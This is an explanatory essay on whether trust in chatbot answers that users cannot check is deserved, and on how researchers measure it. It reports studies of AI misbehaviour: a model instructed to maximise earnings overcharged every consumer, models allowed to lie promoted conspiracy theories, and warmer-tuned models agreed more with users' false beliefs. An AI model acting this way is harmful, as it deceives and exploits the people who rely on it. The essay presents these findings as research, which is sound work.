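# Trust in language-model answers that users cannot check, and how to measure whether it is deserved

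## Trusting an answer you cannot check

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it, and chatbots such as Gemini and Grok let people chat with one. People ask them about medicines, contracts, taxes and repairs, usually because they don't know the subject well, which also makes it hard for them to judge the answers. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study when people believe these answers, whether they are right to, and how to test that with experiments. Part of this research grew out of older work on pilots and ships' crews who depended on automatic controls.

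A patient who has just started on a blood thinner has a bad headache on a Sunday evening. She asks a chatbot whether a common painkiller is safe with her new medicine, and it replies that a few days' use will do no harm. She has no training in pharmacology, the leaflet in the packet is long and technical, and the pharmacy is closed until morning. Her *trust* is her belief that the reply is likely to be right. Her *reliance* is what she then does, whether she takes the tablet, looks for a second source or puts up with the headache. The chatbot's *trustworthiness* is how dependably it gives right answers to questions like hers.

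The tone of an answer will probably not help a patient much in judging whether it is right. In a test reported by BMJ (2026), five chatbots were each asked 50 health questions. They refused only two of the 250 and answered the rest with consistent confidence and few caveats. The quality of the answers varied far more than their tone. They were best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The references, which a careful patient might try to check, were on average only 40% complete.

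### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. In this account, beliefs about the system shape the attitude, which leads to an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. For a single answer to a factual question, it is simpler to treat trust as the belief that the answer is right. One can state this belief as a probability and, over many answers, compare it with how often they are right.

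Belief and act need separate measurements because what people do with an answer depends on more than whether they believe it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, point out that someone may also think poorly of a system and still have to rely on it. The patient might think the reply has only a 50% chance of being right and take the tablet anyway because the pain is unbearable. Or she might be 95% sure of the reply and still wait for the pharmacist, because a bleed would be serious. An observer who saw only what she did would overestimate her trust in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

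Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, finds both errors in recent economic experiments, where people leave useful AI systems unused and rely on deficient ones.

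A user's trust can match a chatbot's accuracy on average and still be wrong for particular kinds of questions. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of questions about common medicines and 65% of questions about rare ones, and a user asks equally many of each. If her trust stays at 80% throughout, it matches the chatbot's average accuracy, but it is 15 points too low for common medicines and 15 points too high for rare ones. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which trust rises and falls with the system's ability from case to case.

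In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) consider a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern, a user can reasonably trust the model on the cases it handles well, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged. They conclude that trust always concerns something specific the model is expected to do, which they call a contract, and that researchers should state the contract explicitly. We therefore can't say whether a chatbot is trustworthy without specifying the task and the kinds of questions.

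### What makes an answer uncheckable

An answer is uncheckable for a user if she cannot find out whether it is correct before she has to use it, with the effort and money she can spare. This depends at least as much on the user and her situation as on the answer. A pharmacist could settle the painkiller question in a minute, and the patient could settle it herself with a phone call on Monday. A tourist who asks for a Polish translation cannot check it, but the waiter who reads it easily can.

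The time spent checking also adds up over many answers. Ten minutes with a reliable source is well worth spending on one question about a blood thinner, but at that rate somebody who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day would need more than three hours to check every answer. They have to choose which answers to check before knowing which are wrong.

Users could check some answers but don't. Accepting these answers is a decision about effort, and often a sensible one. Whether a user could check an answer depends on how much effort one thinks it fair to expect. Users can't check other answers themselves, but an expert could, or time will show whether they were right. Examples include whether two medicines interact and whether a clause in a lease will hold up in court. There are also questions that nobody can yet settle. If no one has studied two medicines in combination, a flat yes or no is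 unjustified, and the best available answer explains what is uncertain.

The difference matters for research as well as for patients. If an expert can settle a question, a researcher can obtain the correct answer, keep it from the participants and see which replies they accept. The researcher has no answer key for questions that nobody can settle, and so is in much the same position as the user.

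Easy questions are of little use for measuring trust. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue that trust requires risk, so a participant who already knows the answer, or who loses nothing if the model is wrong, isn't trusting it, even if she reports on a questionnaire that she is. They reviewed the tasks in ERASER, a collection of datasets for research on explaining language models' decisions, and found only two or three that took a person real effort and also had an undesirable consequence if the model was wrong.

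### Why experience does not correct the mistake

Misplaced trust in ordinary products usually does not last, because a buyer can inspect a chair before paying for it and judge a restaurant after one dinner. But a buyer cannot judge some qualities even after normal use, unless she pays for further information. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) calls these credence qualities. Its example is the removal of an appendix, which is worth doing only if the organ is diseased. The appendix is gone either way, so the patient cannot tell from the result whether she needed the operation.

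Goods and services of this sort are now called credence goods, and both good and bad outcomes can mislead their buyers. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that if a garage replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work as well as if it had replaced them on time, so a smooth drive home does not prove that the repair was needed. A wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up can still start to hurt, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

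The reply about the painkiller has the same character, and some invented numbers bring out how little the patient can learn from using it. Say she starts out 80% sure that the reply is right. Say also that if it is wrong, the combination causes a noticeable bleed in 2 of every 100 people who take it for a few days, and that if it is right nobody bleeds. She takes the painkiller and feels fine. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her trust should now be

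0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.98) ≈ 0.803.

It has gone up by a third of a percentage point. Ten such independent episodes without a bleed would bring it to about 83%. Someone who takes each uneventful week as confirmation will trust the chatbot far more than that. If the chatbot had warned the patient against the tablet, she would not have taken it, and she would have learnt nothing because she would not have seen its effect.

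Users can spot some errors as soon as they use a chatbot's answer, such as code that fails to run or a recipe with ten times too much salt. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists price, interface quality and speed among the things users can usually observe about a chatbot. It lists reliability, the risk of invented content and the later cost of errors among those they often observe only imperfectly, even after use. Users may therefore gradually come to trust a chatbot's accuracy because it is fast and pleasant to use.

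With credence goods, the seller may also know the truth and have a reason to hide it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tests how far people trust a language model in that position, using an experimental market. Each consumer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and could either hire an expert or take a small guaranteed sum. Only the expert could tell how big the problem was. A cheap treatment cured small problems and an expensive one cured both. In the version without rules, the expert could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was instructed to maximise the expert's earnings.

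Without rules, 66% of consumers approached a human expert, compared with 44–50% who approached a language-model expert, depending on what data the model had received beforehand. When a rule required experts to solve the consumer's problem, the shares were nearly equal, at 78% for human experts and 77–78% for language models.

The consumers' extra caution was justified. In the market without rules, the model always supplied the cheap treatment at the high price, whereas only 15 to 20% of human experts chose to overcharge. On average, a group of four consumers facing the model earned at most 3.58 points in total, but would have earned 6.4 if all four had walked away. By this measure, the nearly half of consumers who approached the model still trusted it too much. Information about the model's instructions helped. In a later round, where human experts could delegate their decisions to the model,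 70% of consumers hired an expert when they did not know the model's aim, compared with 56% when they did. Erlei's participants saw the outcomes only at the end, so the experiment does not show whether they would have learnt from experience. The setting is also harsher than the patient's, since the usual worry about a chatbot's medical answer is that it is mistaken, not that someone meant to cheat her.

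### Good reasons and right answers

Since outcomes are such poor guides to whether someone was right to trust an answer, trust has to be judged against the available evidence. *Deserved trust* is trust no greater than the probability, given that evidence, that the answer is right. *False trust* is any trust above that probability. Suppose the patient knows that the chatbot got 90% of drug-interaction questions right in a sound test, and she has no sign that her question is unusual. Then 90% confidence is deserved and 99% is false, even if the reply happens to be correct. The definition sets a maximum for deserved trust but no minimum, so a patient who is only 40% confident despite that test has no false trust, though she may miss out on much useful advice.

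Jacovi, Miller and colleagues make a related distinction between warranted and unwarranted trust, but base it on what causes the trust. Trust is warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so that a change in the system would in principle change the trust. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together, but the interface does not make the predictions any better. If the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, this user would trust it just as much. They add that such trust is unwarranted even if the model is good and the user is never disappointed.

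The two distinctions mostly agree, but there are exceptions. If a patient trusts a chatbot because of a convincingly forged test report, her evidence supports her trust, but the chatbot's real accuracy did not cause it. Another patient's trust may have the right cause, because it rises and falls with the chatbot's accuracy, yet always be ten points too high.

The table has four cases, depending on whether the user has a good reason to trust the answer and whether the answer is correct. A good reason is evidence that justifies as much trust as the user has and as much as the stakes require. A 90% chance of being right may be enough for a recipe but too low for a question about a blood thinner.

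| | Accepted for a good reason | Accepted for a bad reason | Score if one counts errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Deserved trust. The patient knows how well the chatbot did in a relevant test, and the reply is correct. | False trust with a lucky result. She goes by the confident tone, and the reply happens to be correct. | Success in both cases |
| **Wrong answer** | Deserved trust with an unlucky result. She knows the same test, and this reply is one of the few errors. | False trust with a bad result. She goes by the confident tone, and the reply is wrong. | Failure in both cases |

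If we judge trust by counting errors, we misjudge two of the four patients. We credit the one who went by tone and was lucky, and we fault the one who weighed good evidence but got one of the errors that evidence had led her to expect. Likewise, rejecting a right answer can be good judgement if the grounds for believing it were weak.

Researchers often score reliance by outcome. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used what they call the traditional view, in which following correct advice counts as appropriate reliance and following incorrect advice counts as over-reliance. Under this view, a participant who already had the right answer before receiving advice that agreed with it is scored as having relied appropriately, even if she never read the advice.

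More counting will not solve this problem, as a comparison of two groups of 100 patients shows. The first group has seen the chatbot's test results and puts its trust at 90%. The second goes by the chatbot's tone and puts its trust at 99%. All 200 patients accept the reply, and the chatbot is right 90% of the time, so each group accepts about 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Suppose someone then replaces the chatbot with one that writes just as well but is right only 60% of the time, and publishes the new test results. The first group learns of the results and starts phoning pharmacists. The second keeps accepting the replies, about 40 of which are wrong.

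Jacovi, Miller and colleagues propose measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and then measuring trust again. They take the size of the change in trust as the degree to which it was warranted. When users cannot check the answers, trust may stay the same because they were judging answers by their tone all along, or because they saw no sign that the system had changed. In the second case, even a very careful user would have kept believing the answers.

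## What can justify trust without checking

Philosophers studied this problem long before chatbots existed, because people take most of what they know from others. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He would not have time to gather the evidence for all of them. He argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Her reasons concern the expert's competence rather than the claim itself, and she may be unable to assess or even understand the expert's evidence.

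Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who rejected her doctor's diagnosis and made her own would usually end up with a worse one. He allows exceptions, such as when the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He also points out that a chain of people who rely on one another must end with someone who has the evidence.

This account is hard to apply to a language model. Hardwig's expert has carried out a long and systematic inquiry, whereas a chatbot has not run any trials of blood thinners. One could treat the chatbot as passing on what pharmacologists have found, but then the patient needs a reason to think it does so accurately. Or one can ignore how it arrives at its answers and ask only how often they are right. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) defines expertise in a way that suits the second approach. Under its definition,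 an expert has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to find true answers to new questions.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, the judgement of third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past record. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, criticises this approach but accepts one of its starting points, that a novice has little hope of settling the question herself because training gives the experts too large an advantage. A chatbot user is in the novice's position when the chatbot contradicts a website, and in a similar one when she has a single answer and must decide whether to believe it.

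Arguments give a novice limited help because she usually can't judge their premises. Goldman suggests that she can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. A chatbot will answer any objection fluently within seconds, whether or not it is right, and will argue the opposite case just as fluently if the user asks.

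Credentials justify some trust because established experts have tested the holder on a field's methods and basic facts. If a person passes a pharmacology exam, it is reasonable to infer that they can also handle cases that were not in it. That inference is less secure for a model, whose strengths and weaknesses may not follow the human pattern, so its score is best treated as a measure of how well it answers exam questions. Another model's verdict is no substitute for an examiner's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models to grade other models' answers and found that each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. When both made the same mistake, the grader marked the answer correct.

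A source's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot's developer has a commercial reason to make it useful, even though the chatbot earns no fee for a particular answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that developers are often unwilling to have their models withhold doubtful answers, because the models would withhold many good ones as well. If so, a user should not treat getting an answer as a sign that the chatbot had good grounds for it. She can infer from an interest which way an answer might be biased, but not how likely it is to be right.

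### A record on similar questions

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence, but it is unclear how a novice who cannot judge the expert's answers could know that earlier ones were right. He replies that some answers become easy to check with time. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Likewise, people who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell that it is running again.

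The painkiller reply never becomes easy to check in this way, because the patient will probably feel fine whether it was right or wrong. She needs a record of the model's accuracy on questions like hers, compiled by someone who knows the correct answers. Statisticians call the set of cases used to estimate a probability the reference class. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) show how much the choice of class matters in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two answers. The models' accuracy averaged 92% on pairs from RewardBench, a general test of such judgements, but 71% on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection concerned with safety.

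A narrower reference class fits the question better but contains fewer cases. Suppose a chatbot answered 1,000 questions about drug interactions and got 900 right, including 18 of the 20 about blood thinners. Both shares are 90%, but allowing for chance in the choice of questions, its true accuracy could be roughly 88% to 92% on drug interactions overall and about 70% to 97% on blood thinners. The patient has to choose between a precise estimate for a broader set of questions and an imprecise one for questions like hers. Her own past chats are even weaker evidence because there are so few of them, apart from any problem with how people generalise from past answers.

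The record must also come from the version of the model that people are using. Developers replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name or appearance. They also change its instructions or its access to web search, and any of these changes can alter the answers. A new version may well be better on average but worse at drug interactions, and nobody can tell without repeating the test. An old test result is still some evidence after an update, because successive versions often have much in common, but it supports less confidence.

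### When several answers agree

A second opinion seems an obvious remedy, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. He proves the point with Bayes' rule, which for two advisers, X and Y, who both endorse a claim can take this form:

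new odds = old odds × [P(X endorses it | true) ÷ P(X endorses it | false)] × [P(Y endorses it | X does, true) ÷ P(Y endorses it | X does, false)].

If a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an adviser X who is right 80% of the time says it is true, the odds that it is true rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second adviser Y is equally reliable and makes mistakes independently, Y's agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If Y merely repeats X, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if Y agrees with X only some of the time but is equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong.

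The simplest way to collect several opinions is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. Models choose their words partly at random, so the answer may change. But all the answers come from the same training and can share its mistakes, so they can agree and still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, a small model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

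Challenging the model gives a little more evidence of whether its answer is right. Wang and colleagues searched for texts that might contradict each unanimous answer, showed them to the model and had it answer again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the question set, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A change is therefore a useful warning, though most wrong answers stayed the same. Wang and colleagues combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, and released only the unanimous answers that scored well. On MedQA they released rather more than half, of which 9.0% were wrong. They can guarantee an upper limit on the error rate only if new questions come from the same population as those used to set the rule, so this method also needs a suitable reference class.

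Different models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

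The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study erred together on RewardBench 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 would mean that they always failed together. Shared errors make a second opinion less useful. Suppose two models are each right on 92% of RewardBench choices and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. By a rough calculation, both will be wrong about 4.8% of the time and both right about 88.8% of the time, so when they agree they are wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with 8% for one model alone. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong in less than 1% of the cases where they agree.

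A user who knows which model is best can get more accurate answers from it than from a majority vote of several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different one, because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

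Agreement between models works well when their mistakes differ, as arithmetic slips tend to. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus among different models can identify correct reasoning better than a model trained to score each step. It also examines six science questions on which four models agreed on an answer that the key marked as wrong. Two of the answers were right but in an unexpected format. The other four were shared mistakes, such as giving an energy per mole when the key gave it per gram, and further voting among these models would not have exposed them.

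Knowing which models tend to fail separately would help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, adjusting for wrong answers that all models tend to give. Models shared fewer errors when their texts had fewer patterns in common, as measured by how well a file-compression program could shrink them together, but not when their answers to open-ended prompts differed more in meaning. Shared error was about half as high in the most different pairs as in the most similar, but still above the level expected by chance. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Agreement between the two groups is therefore more independent, but the small models were also much less accurate, so each of their votes is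 worth less.

### What a citation proves

A citation is relevant to Hardwig's chain because it points to someone who may have the evidence, though it is not on Goldman's list. It justifies trust in a claim only if the cited page exists, supports that claim and is reliable. Suppose the chatbot links to a hospital leaflet on blood thinners to support its reply about the painkiller, but the leaflet discusses only a different painkiller. The leaflet does not support the reply, even though the link works and everything in the leaflet may be true.

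*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that the systems it tested invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. Other citations lead to real pages that don't support the claim, a problem that *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tests for. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, citation accuracy on that test ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to 94% for Claude with web search. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found much lower citation accuracy, 40% to 68%, in three search engines that write their answers with a language model.

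These figures come from different systems, tasks and ways of grading, and the grading can be lenient. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific assistants, uses a model to grade citations. When only a source's title is available, the model is instructed to count the source as supporting a claim if the title suggests that it is probably relevant. A support rate can also be inflated if it leaves out links to invented addresses. If 8% of a chatbot's links lead nowhere, and 90% of the remaining pages support their claims, then only 83% of all its citations lead to a page that supports the claim.

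A long list of sources is weak evidence that any one claim is supported. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research produced by far the most supported citations, about 111 per report, but a smaller proportion of its citations were supported than of Perplexity's. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) add in *PaperTrail* that citations usually point to a whole document or passage. A reader may be unable to tell which part of a sentence the source supports, or whether the answer omits something important from the source.

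Users also see only some of what the search found. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in real conversations ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. Leaving out irrelevant pages is fine, but users cannot tell whether an omitted page contradicted the answer.

### The model's own confidence

The remaining thing that could justify trust is the model's own confidence. Researchers can estimate it by asking the model how sure it is, reading the probabilities it assigns to its words, or measuring how much its answers vary. Yona, Geva and Matias examine how useful these signals are for short factual questions that a model answers without searching. They use "calibration" to mean that confidence matches how often the model is right over many answers, and "discrimination" to mean the ability to tell right answers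 from wrong ones. A model's confidence, like a user's trust, can be calibrated and still be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers, marks each one "60% sure" and gets 120 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to accept. A second chatbot marks 100 answers "95% sure" and gets 95 of them right, then marks another 100 "25% sure" and gets 25 right. It also gets 120 right and is just as well calibrated, but its user can tell which half to rely on.

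The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The chatbot that always says 60% scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and perfect separation scores 1. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, values for realistic factual questions clustered between about 0.70 and 0.85. One method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, so the wrong answer would have the higher confidence in about one pair in five. Several of the figures come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

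To illustrate this range, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. The model could lower its error rate by declining to answer when its confidence fell below a threshold, but to reach 5% it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would keep only 36 of its 75 correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss would become negligible only at 0.95 or more.

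A user also needs to know what the 5% is a percentage of. If it means 5 wrong answers for every 100 questions asked, then 5 of the 41 answers she receives, or 12%, would be wrong.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that this gap will be hard to close, because a model may contain no signal that reliably separates its errors from its knowledge. Critics could reply that models do represent whether a statement is true, and that researchers only need better ways to read that representation. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for the many rarely mentioned facts, where most of the problem lies, but they do not rule it out.

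One proposal is that the wording of an answer should match the model's internal uncertainty, defined by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose a model gives a group of answers with 60% confidence, and 60% of them are right. Withholding them all would deprive users of the correct answers, and stating them all without hedging would mislead users about the other 40%. If the model instead gives the answers and marks them as uncertain, users get the correct ones and can decide whether the odds are good enough for their purposes. This works only if users understand the hedge and the model's hedging reflects its actual uncertainty. A model might instead learn to sound doubtful whenever a question contains a rare name.

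The proposal cannot help with confident errors, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. If a model would give the same wrong answer every time, wording that matches its internal state will sound sure, and only better knowledge will correct the mistake. In Wang and colleagues' results, a small model gave the same answer eight times out of eight on 746 exam questions, so by this standard it should have sounded confident on all of them, including the 100 it got wrong. Its confident answers would have been right about 87% of the time on those questions and about 21% of the time on the expert-level ones. To know how much to trust a confident answer, a patient would need a record of how often that model is right when it sounds sure on questions like hers.

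## How people judge answers they cannot check

The patient with the headache has no such record to consult on a Sunday evening, but she still has to make up her mind about the reply. She can't tell whether it is correct, so she considers whether it is clear, sounds sure and mentions her blood thinner, and whether the chatbot has been right before. Among people these signs are often a fair guide, since a pharmacist who explains a medicine clearly usually understands it. She may never notice that she is deciding whether the reply is right by asking whether it looks like the work of someone who knows the subject.

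People learn to judge answers by visible features, or cues, from dealing with other people, and these cues may not work as well with chatbots. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. A cue is evidence that an answer is right only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose that 80% of the right answers a reader gets from people are well written, and 40% of the wrong ones. Good writing then doubles the odds that an answer is right, so if she starts out 80% confident, or 4 to 1, she should go up to 8 to 1, or 89%. But if a chatbot writes 99% of its answers well, whether they are right or wrong, good writing doesn't change the odds, and she should stay at 80%. If she goes up to 89% anyway, she is overconfident by nine percentage points.

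### Fluent and confident answers

Fluency is almost no guide to whether a chatbot's answer is right. A garbled answer would be a warning, but chatbots seldom give one. People still give credit for fluency. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises research in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The university attributes this to the fluent language. If that is right, the errors must have lowered the eloquent system's ratings, because otherwise it should have scored higher than the curt one. These users may therefore have had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the difference in style offset its effect on their ratings.

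Layout and references can have a similar effect. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people found well-structured, fluent answers more trustworthy, whether or not the answers were true. People also tended to trust answers with references, even invented or irrelevant ones, until they looked the references up.

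Confident wording is a useful cue only if it matches the model's internal confidence, and the chatbots in the BMJ test sounded sure about almost everything. Aalborg University describes an experiment with 24 participants, who rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source when it sounded confident. Some, however, became sceptical when the chatbot seemed too sure, especially if it couldn't back up what it said, and others found it more honest when it admitted to being unsure. The group is too small to show how common each reaction is, but people who react to the same wording in opposite ways cannot all be judging it correctly.

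### A conversational manner

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a chatty manner makes people trust false health information. They recruited 477 adults and told them they were helping to test a new health assistant. One of the assistant's claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). In half of the conditions, the assistant was conversational. It made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and typed its replies out gradually. In the other half, it replied instantly and impersonally, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help*.

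People trusted the conversational version of the assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. The chatty manner weakened that assumption, and people who saw the assistant as less like a machine trusted its answers more. According to the Russian newspaper Век's account of the experiment, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the chatty manner did not make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective.

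Greetings, small talk and gradual typing don't help a user judge whether ginger cures cancer. When the model uses details the user gave earlier, that helps a little. If a reply about a painkiller mentions the patient's blood thinner, she knows that it addresses her situation, but it may still be wrong about how the two medicines interact.

A warm tone may even be a sign that an answer is less reliable. According to a Polish news report, GeekWeek's *Miłe chatboty częściej się mylą i sieją dezinformację. Naukowcy ostrzegają*, researchers at Oxford adjusted several models, including GPT-4o, to answer more warmly. The adjusted models made 10% to 30% more errors and were 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. When a user suggested that Hitler had escaped to Argentina, the standard model flatly denied it, while the warm one replied that some people think so. However, the study compared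 two versions of a model, so it is no evidence that a single chatbot's warmer answers are wrong more often than its cooler ones.

Friendly behaviour doesn't always make people more credulous. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to fall for invented content. Politeness is not the same as chattiness, so an effect found for one may not hold for the other.

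Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants could check the claims. One group could not, one had to press a button that checked the information before continuing, and one could choose whether to press it. Another group saw only a cue. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a checking button that did not work. In both accounts, the cue alone made little or no difference to trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button and saw the result.

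When people could choose whether to press the button, 61 of 122 did. Those 61 may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the group that had to press it gives a better test of what checking does. The button also let people quickly check an answer they otherwise couldn't, an option the patient doesn't have.

All the claims tested were false, so every check gave people a reason to lower their trust. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, most checks would confirm the answer. The experiment also can't show whether a chatty manner makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or raises their trust in both equally.

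### Convincing detail and the name of the source

A language model can supply as many details as anyone asks for, whereas a person who is making something up often runs out. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked to a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Both kinds of argument shifted beliefs substantially. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and afterwards they reported more trust in AI.

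When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, its arguments for the conspiracy theories became far less persuasive. This suggests that false or misleading details had accounted for much of their effect. However, arguments against the theories produced more large changes in belief than arguments for them, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading arguments. GPT-5.2, one of the newer models, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Detail may be a better sign of accuracy when a chatbot has not been instructed to deceive.

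People also judge an answer by who seems to have given it. Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) reports on research from the University of Waterloo and University College London in which users rated answers from AI systems as more credible than human answers with identical content. A reader who can't check the content ought to take the source into account. If she knows that one source is right 90% of the time on such questions and another 70%, she should trust the first more, even when their answers are identical. But it is a mistake to prefer one source without knowing anything about either's record.

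### From past answers to new ones

Most users can check a chatbot's answers about their own job, town or hobby. If these are right, they may also trust it on subjects they know nothing about. How far they should do so depends on how well its accuracy on the familiar subjects predicts its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one gets 99% of easy questions right and 90% of hard ones, and a weak one gets 90% and 50%. At first she should expect it to get 70% of hard questions right. One right answer to an easy question raises her estimate only to 71%, since even a weak chatbot usually manages easy questions, but one wrong answer lowers it to 54%. Twenty right answers in a row raise it to 85%. This assumes only two kinds of chatbot. If a third kind gets 99% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, she cannot tell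 it apart from a strong one, however many easy questions it gets right.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people infer from a language model's answer to one question whether it will answer another correctly. They asked people how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks including law, mathematics and reasoning puzzles.

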